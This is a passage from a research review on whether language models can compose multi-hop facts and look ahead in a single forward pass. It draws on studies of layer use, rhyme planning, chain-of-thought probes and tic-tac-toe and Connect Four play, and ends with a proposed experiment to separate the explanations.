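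*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes an attempt to get around this by changing the training text. The researchers added combined facts in nine formats about some of their invented people and none about the others. The best mixture of formats raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for the people with combined facts, but accuracy for the others stayed at 1–2% with every format. Some formats made the model forget individual facts about this second group, though the failure persisted with formats that preserved most of those facts.

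Spelling out the reasoning in the training text did not help by itself. When the added text named the friend who linked two facts, direct answers were right only 2% of the time. When it gave the same combined facts without naming the friend, they were right 54% of the time, or 71% if the facts were in a database-like format instead of sentences. The model evidently needed training text that left out the linking step. No format improved three-hop answers, which stayed at 1–2% even for people with combined facts. The added text contained only two-hop combinations, so the gain from two-hop training did not extend to three hops.

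### When more parameters stop helping

Adding parameters did not improve accuracy on two-hop questions about the people without combined facts. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters all got 1% of these questions right. Karmim and colleagues argue that no number of parameters can make up for missing training examples. This is plausible for their setup, but they tested only two relations and fairly small models. They also cite the gap that Press and colleagues found in GPT-3 as evidence that scale doesn't help, although Khandelwal and Pavlick later found smaller gaps in larger models.

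Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, looked for the smallest model that could draw conclusions from a given set of facts. They trained models of many sizes on facts such as "A is B's father", but left out some that followed from others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, the model could work out that A is C's grandfather. In the test, the model had to choose the missing person or thing from ten options.

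Accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain model size, and larger models could do worse if they trained too long. Wang, Yue and colleagues instead found a late improvement, but the two groups used different tasks and data. The smallest sufficient size grew in proportion to a measure of how much information is involved in searching through the facts. Each parameter could handle about 0.008 bits, so a set of facts with 8,000 bits would require about a million parameters.

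This result is about how much material a model can reason about, and it can't be converted into a number of steps. Wang, Tan and colleagues enlarged their models by both adding layers and widening them, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

### Whether large models use their extra layers

The small models that Yao and colleagues trained used successive layers for successive hops. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign of this in large general-purpose models. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how the rest of its computation changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on its computations at later tokens, but it did affect the prediction of the next token. These layers seemed mostly to refine a prediction the model had already formed.

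The researchers then checked whether the model used its later layers more on harder questions. They gave it MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops and competition maths problems of different difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The model's use of its layers did not change with the number of hops or the difficulty of the problems.

But their method could miss some serial reasoning. It measured how a layer affects later tokens, but a model can take the last step of a chain at the final token before the answer, where the result directly affects the prediction. Biran and colleagues found the answer to two-hop questions at that token. Some MQuAKE questions also allow shortcuts, so a four-hop question may not require four lookups. The result also doesn't hold for every model and task, since Gurnee and colleagues found intermediate results in successive layers of Opus 4.5 on an arithmetic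 problem with three dependent steps.

Csordás and colleagues also compared models of different depths. They used a linear formula to try to predict the vectors in each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those in each layer of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. The researchers conclude that the larger model mostly does the same computation in smaller steps. The matches support this, but the larger model could still do some extra reasoning on hard questions without changing which layers match best on average.

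Training seems to affect how models use their layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers, as in the models that Yao and colleagues studied. Fine-tuning a Llama model on maths mostly did not produce this pattern. These few examples suggest that extra layers give a model room for more steps but don't ensure that it learns to use them.

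### Why a better commercial model doesn't settle the question

Suppose a company's new model can answer four-hop questions directly, while its predecessor could manage at most three hops. The improvement may come from more layers, more parameters, better training text, a different order of training or a different amount of practice on such questions. Companies usually change several of these at once and publish few details. Karmim and colleagues point out that outsiders can't diagnose why a proprietary model fails to combine facts when they don't know what it trained on. For the same reason, they can't attribute an improvement to a particular cause.

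Yao and colleagues doubled the number of four-hop training questions from one million to two million, and accuracy rose from 6% to 100% with the same architecture and the same number of training updates. Comparing only the scores of two models could therefore be misleading, because a large gap can come from training data rather than depth.

Open models allow better comparisons, but newer ones differ from older ones in more than size. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, tested models on 15 problems that require connecting facts in several documents. Llama 3 8B solved 5, and the older, larger Llama 2 13B solved 1. When the researchers split the work among three copies of each model, the scores rose to 12 and 3. The prompts asked for written reasoning and allowed up to 50 guesses, so these scores don't measure direct answers,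 but they illustrate that a newer model can outperform an older one with more parameters.

Comparing models of different sizes from the same family avoids some of these problems, because they often share much of their training data. But it can't separate the effect of depth from that of size, because the larger models usually have both more layers and wider ones, as in Gemma 3. Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 open models, deeper ones generally did better on a set of standard tests, even after adjusting for other measures of size. That adjustment can't account for undisclosed differences in training.

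## Looking ahead in text and in easy games

Training teaches a language model to predict one token at a time, but good writing often requires planning ahead. For example, a rhyme is easier to complete if the writer chooses the last word before starting the line.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude plans many words ahead. The evidence came from the same study that swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

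When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model prepared for "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a line ending in "light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the earlier words fit "green" even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

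The number of words between a plan and its result is a poor measure of serial reasoning. "Rabbit" is the seventh word of its line, but finding it doesn't take seven steps, because a network can use the sound suggested by "grab it" and the animal suggested by "carrot" at the same time. The model also runs a new forward pass for every token before "rabbit", so it can change the plan as it writes.

### Answers that appear only at the end

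In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for plans inside models that were reasoning in writing. They used probes at tokens along the chain of thought to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They tested two models on 12 data sets, ranging from common-sense questions to competition maths. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the same tasks because they expected it to reason more decisively.

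In one task, the model reads a string of 5 to 100 digits and decides whether a particular digit appears an odd or even number of times. When the specially trained model had one digit left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 51%, about the same as a guess. After the last digit, this rose to 97%. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 51% to 94%.

The answers to common-sense and general-knowledge questions were often partly readable within the first few tokens. But in almost all tasks, these early readings were less accurate than the answers the model gave without a chain of thought, so Xu, Yu and colleagues regard them as a rough impression rather than the result of a plan. The readings were still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. When a probe was confident within the first five tokens, the researchers made Qwen3-32B answer immediately. The model skipped its reasoning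 on 16% of common-sense questions and 12% of general-knowledge questions, but never on the digit-counting task. Average accuracy over all 12 data sets fell by 0.03 percentage points.

The other probes also found little long-range planning. For the next two tokens, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time, but accuracy fell for later tokens except where the reasoning followed a regular pattern. The probes mostly failed to predict the length of the reasoning. They did better on digit counting, but the length in that task depends mainly on how many digits the question contains.

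Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that models plan only a short way ahead, but these results may understate what a model could do, because a model that is about to count the last digit in writing has little need to compute the total beforehand. The model could also have planned to count the digits one by one without having computed the answer. Probes for upcoming tokens could also miss a flexible plan, since a model can plan to end a line with "rabbit" before the number of preceding words is fixed.

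Direct answers are a better test of ability. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B got 47% of digit-counting questions right, and 45% of questions about whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. Guessing would give 50% on both. On grade-school maths problems with five answer options, it got 49% right, compared with 98% when it could reason first. Guessing would give 20%.

These results are compatible with the rhyme experiment. A model can find a rhyme in a single pass from a few clues in the previous line, but whether a count is odd or even depends on every digit.

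### Preparing a word and comparing moves

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes simpler tests of planning in rhymes and question answering. It describes a model as planning when the model chooses the next token to prepare for a later one that it predicts. A model can meet this definition just by anticipating a likely ending and writing towards it. Comparing alternatives requires more, because the model has to work out where each option leads and choose by the results. Claude had two rhymes available, but the experiments don't show that it tried out a line for each.

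Looking ahead in a game requires considering more than the likely continuation, because a plan that works against the opponent's expected reply may lose to a different one. Jenner and colleagues found that a chess network's choice can depend on a move two plies later, but that network had trained only on chess. Researchers often study language models with easier games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, where players try to get three or four in a row, respectively.

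### One position, four demands

In the tic-tac-toe position below, it is X's turn. The squares are labelled A to I from left to right and top to bottom, and the remaining letters mark the empty squares.

| X | O | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | X | F |
| G | H | O |

A model must first read the board. As in chess, an illegal move such as B is not evidence about lookahead. Such errors can be common. In *LLM CHESS*, a 2025 benchmark, models without special training for reasoning had an instruction-following error rate of 71.9%, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models.

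Suppose X plays G and O answers at D. X can now win by playing C, which completes the line C–E–G. Seeing this win requires looking only at the current move, so a model that misses it has probably failed to check the lines. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes a game in which Gemini 2.0 Flash missed such a win and cites it as a sign of limited strategic reasoning, but the miss is weak evidence of limited lookahead.

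Suppose X starts with C instead. O has to block at G, which gives O both G and I. X can't win immediately and must play H to stop O from completing the bottom row. A model can find this block by considering O's next move, two plies from the current position, or by checking for a line with two O's and an empty square, without looking ahead.

The best first move is G (or D), because it creates a fork. After G, X threatens to complete both A–D–G and C–E–G, and O can block only one, so X wins on the third ply. If a model reads the board correctly and reliably completes and blocks lines but misses forks, its errors are evidence that it isn't looking three plies ahead.

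However, finding a fork doesn't prove that a network is looking ahead. It could instead look for lines that contain one X and no O, which here are A–D–G, D–E–F and C–E–G, and then count how many of them pass through each empty square. D and G each lie on two, so either makes a fork. The network can check all the lines at once and then all the squares at once, without considering any reply by O.

This shortcut can be misleading in defence. If X holds two opposite corners, A and I, and O holds the centre, X threatens to make a fork at C or G. If O takes C to prevent this, X has to block at G, which creates a fork with threats at D and H, and O loses. O should instead take a side square such as B, which forces X to block at H and leads to a draw with good play. A correct answer here is better evidence of lookahead, unless the model has memorised this well-known trap.

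### Immediate moves in tic-tac-toe

Brief searches in October 2026 found no direct-answer results for current frontier models on tic-tac-toe and none for any language model on Connect Four. The available evidence comes from smaller models.

*LLMs for Game Theory* (Banfi and Gamage, 2026) tested LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on 100 games per condition. When the model gave its move directly, its losses exceeded its wins by 11.6% of games. With one chain of thought per move, the difference was 8.2%. If each figure comes from 100 games, chance could easily account for this improvement. The model's skill is also hard to judge, because the program replaced its move with a random one after repeated invalid answers. The opponent's strength is unclear too, because the published formula would make the opponent prefer its worst moves, though this may be a misprint.

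The researchers also put similar positions and their best moves into the prompt. This reduced the deficit for direct answers to 5.2% or 2.8%, depending on how they chose the number of examples. The model could have improved by copying from similar positions, without looking any further ahead.

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. They used ordinary tic-tac-toe and three unfamiliar variants, one of them played on the corners of two joined cubes. The positions called for wins, blocks, forks, defences against forks, or quieter moves. Reasoning mode substantially improved the original model's accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. In the variants, it made little difference or lowered accuracy, so a lack of written reasoning can't be the main reason for the failures there. However, the prompt allowed step-by-step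 reasoning even when reasoning mode was off, so the comparison may understate the benefit of writing.

The original Qwen3-8B also played much worse than a simple program that only completes its own lines and blocks the opponent's, even after the researchers optimised the prompt. A player that reliably did both should at least match the program, so many of the model's mistakes must have been more basic than missing a fork.

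Training the model on best moves, with no reasoning in the examples, made its direct choices considerably more accurate. The architecture hadn't changed, so it can't have been the only thing limiting accuracy before. But accuracy improved most on positions from the training set, which suggests that the model had partly memorised moves.

### Losing an easy game with time to reason

The best-known failures in easy games come from models that could reason before every move. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, with high reasoning effort where the provider offered that setting. All three played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. In Connect Four, each won all ten games against random play and lost all ten against a search program that simulated 5,000 games before each move. They made 6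 to 14 moves on average before losing.

Models can lose in this way even when they can look ahead internally. GPT-5.4, for example, could choose the right first node five steps ahead in the star-graph tests, without examples or written reasoning. Being able to follow a path through a graph evidently doesn't guarantee good play against an opponent.

These losses, like the results of whole chess games, can't show whether a model overlooked three pieces in a row or missed a combination several moves deep. The models could also write out their reasoning, so the losses don't measure the limit of a single forward pass.

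### Unfamiliar boards and memorised ones

The way a prompt shows the board can affect play. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024) gave models the board as a list of moves, a text drawing or an image. None of the tic-tac-toe games with images ended in a draw. Perfect play by both sides always leads to a draw, so at least one player in each game made a serious mistake, perhaps because it misread the image.

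Models may also make more errors in unfamiliar positions. Rada and Lisý found that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave an illegal or unreadable answer in 8 of 100 games against a perfect tic-tac-toe player. Against a weaker opponent, it did so in 23 games. They suggest that the weaker player's mistakes led to positions the model had rarely seen in training.

Reasoning models also do worse in some new games. *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find a win, a block or a fork in the same four games that Sha and colleagues used. DeepSeek-R1 got 89% right in ordinary tic-tac-toe but 59% in the cube game. The cube game has more possible moves and a harder layout, so unfamiliarity may account for only part of the drop.

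Success is just as ambiguous, because a model could play well from memory without looking ahead. There are only 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill a tic-tac-toe board with X's, O's and empty squares, and most of them can't occur in a game. A model could memorise good moves for many of the rest, especially if it treated rotated and mirrored positions as the same.

Rada and Lisý tried to rule this out by disguising the game. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged in a square grid where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version added 5 to every number. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a best move 99% of the time in the harder version and 96% on the ordinary board, although only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries named tic-tac-toe. Two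 other models did clearly worse than on the ordinary board.

This is good evidence that Flash-Lite didn't depend on remembering the usual board. Rada and Lisý acknowledge that it might still have recognised the game without naming it. It was also able to reason in writing, so a similar test without written reasoning would be more informative about lookahead in a single pass.

### Why three hops aren't three plies

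A model that can recall a chain of three facts can't necessarily look three plies ahead. In a typical three-hop question, each lookup has one result, so there is only one chain to follow. In the first position above, X has five moves, O has four replies to each, and X then has three moves, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences. X also needs a winning answer to each of O's replies, as in a forced mate in chess.

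Branching can make even short chains difficult. Detkov and colleagues found that the models they tested could follow three lookups in a prompt when each lookup had one result, but often failed at two lookups when each had several results. Each move in a game also changes the position, so a player looking ahead has to update the board as well as choose the next move.

The conversion can also fail in the other direction. Counting open lines finds a three-ply fork in two rounds of parallel work, which may take less sequential computation than recalling three facts. Researchers would therefore need to measure a model's steps in the game itself rather than estimate them from its score on factual chains.

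### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could give a model equal numbers of tic-tac-toe positions that require completing a line, blocking one, making a fork or avoiding the opposite-corners trap. The model would have to give its move as a single token, with no text before it. It would also answer separate questions about which squares were free and which player held each of the others.

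Each position would appear as a grid, as a list and in the number game. In the number game, the trap arises when the opponent holds 2 and 8 and the model holds 5. Taking 4 or 6 then loses, while taking 1, 3, 7 or 9 draws. Some games would have randomly chosen winning lines, so that the model couldn't rely on remembered positions. A program would work out the best moves in each of these games.

The researchers would then train a copy of the model on a mixture of easy and hard positions, without written reasoning, and test it on new ones. They would have to keep rotated and mirrored versions of the training positions out of the test. Finally, they would let the original model reason in writing. The explanations predict different results:

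| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The board format is confusing | The model misreads squares, and its accuracy changes with the format |
| The model relies on memorised positions | It plays well on the usual board but poorly with new winning lines |
| The model hasn't learned a suitable method | Training improves its direct answers on new positions |
| The computation doesn't fit into one pass | It reads, completes and blocks correctly, but still misses forks and traps after training unless it can write |

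The last result would still leave some doubt, because the star-graph experiments showed that a network can fail to learn a method it is able to carry out. Researchers would have to try training on several mixtures of easy and hard positions before attributing the failure to the architecture.

When an open model avoids the trap, they could also replace its internal representation of the opponent's forced reply with that of a harmless one and see whether it now takes the losing corner. If it takes the corner much more often than after random changes of the same size, its first move probably depended on the reply.
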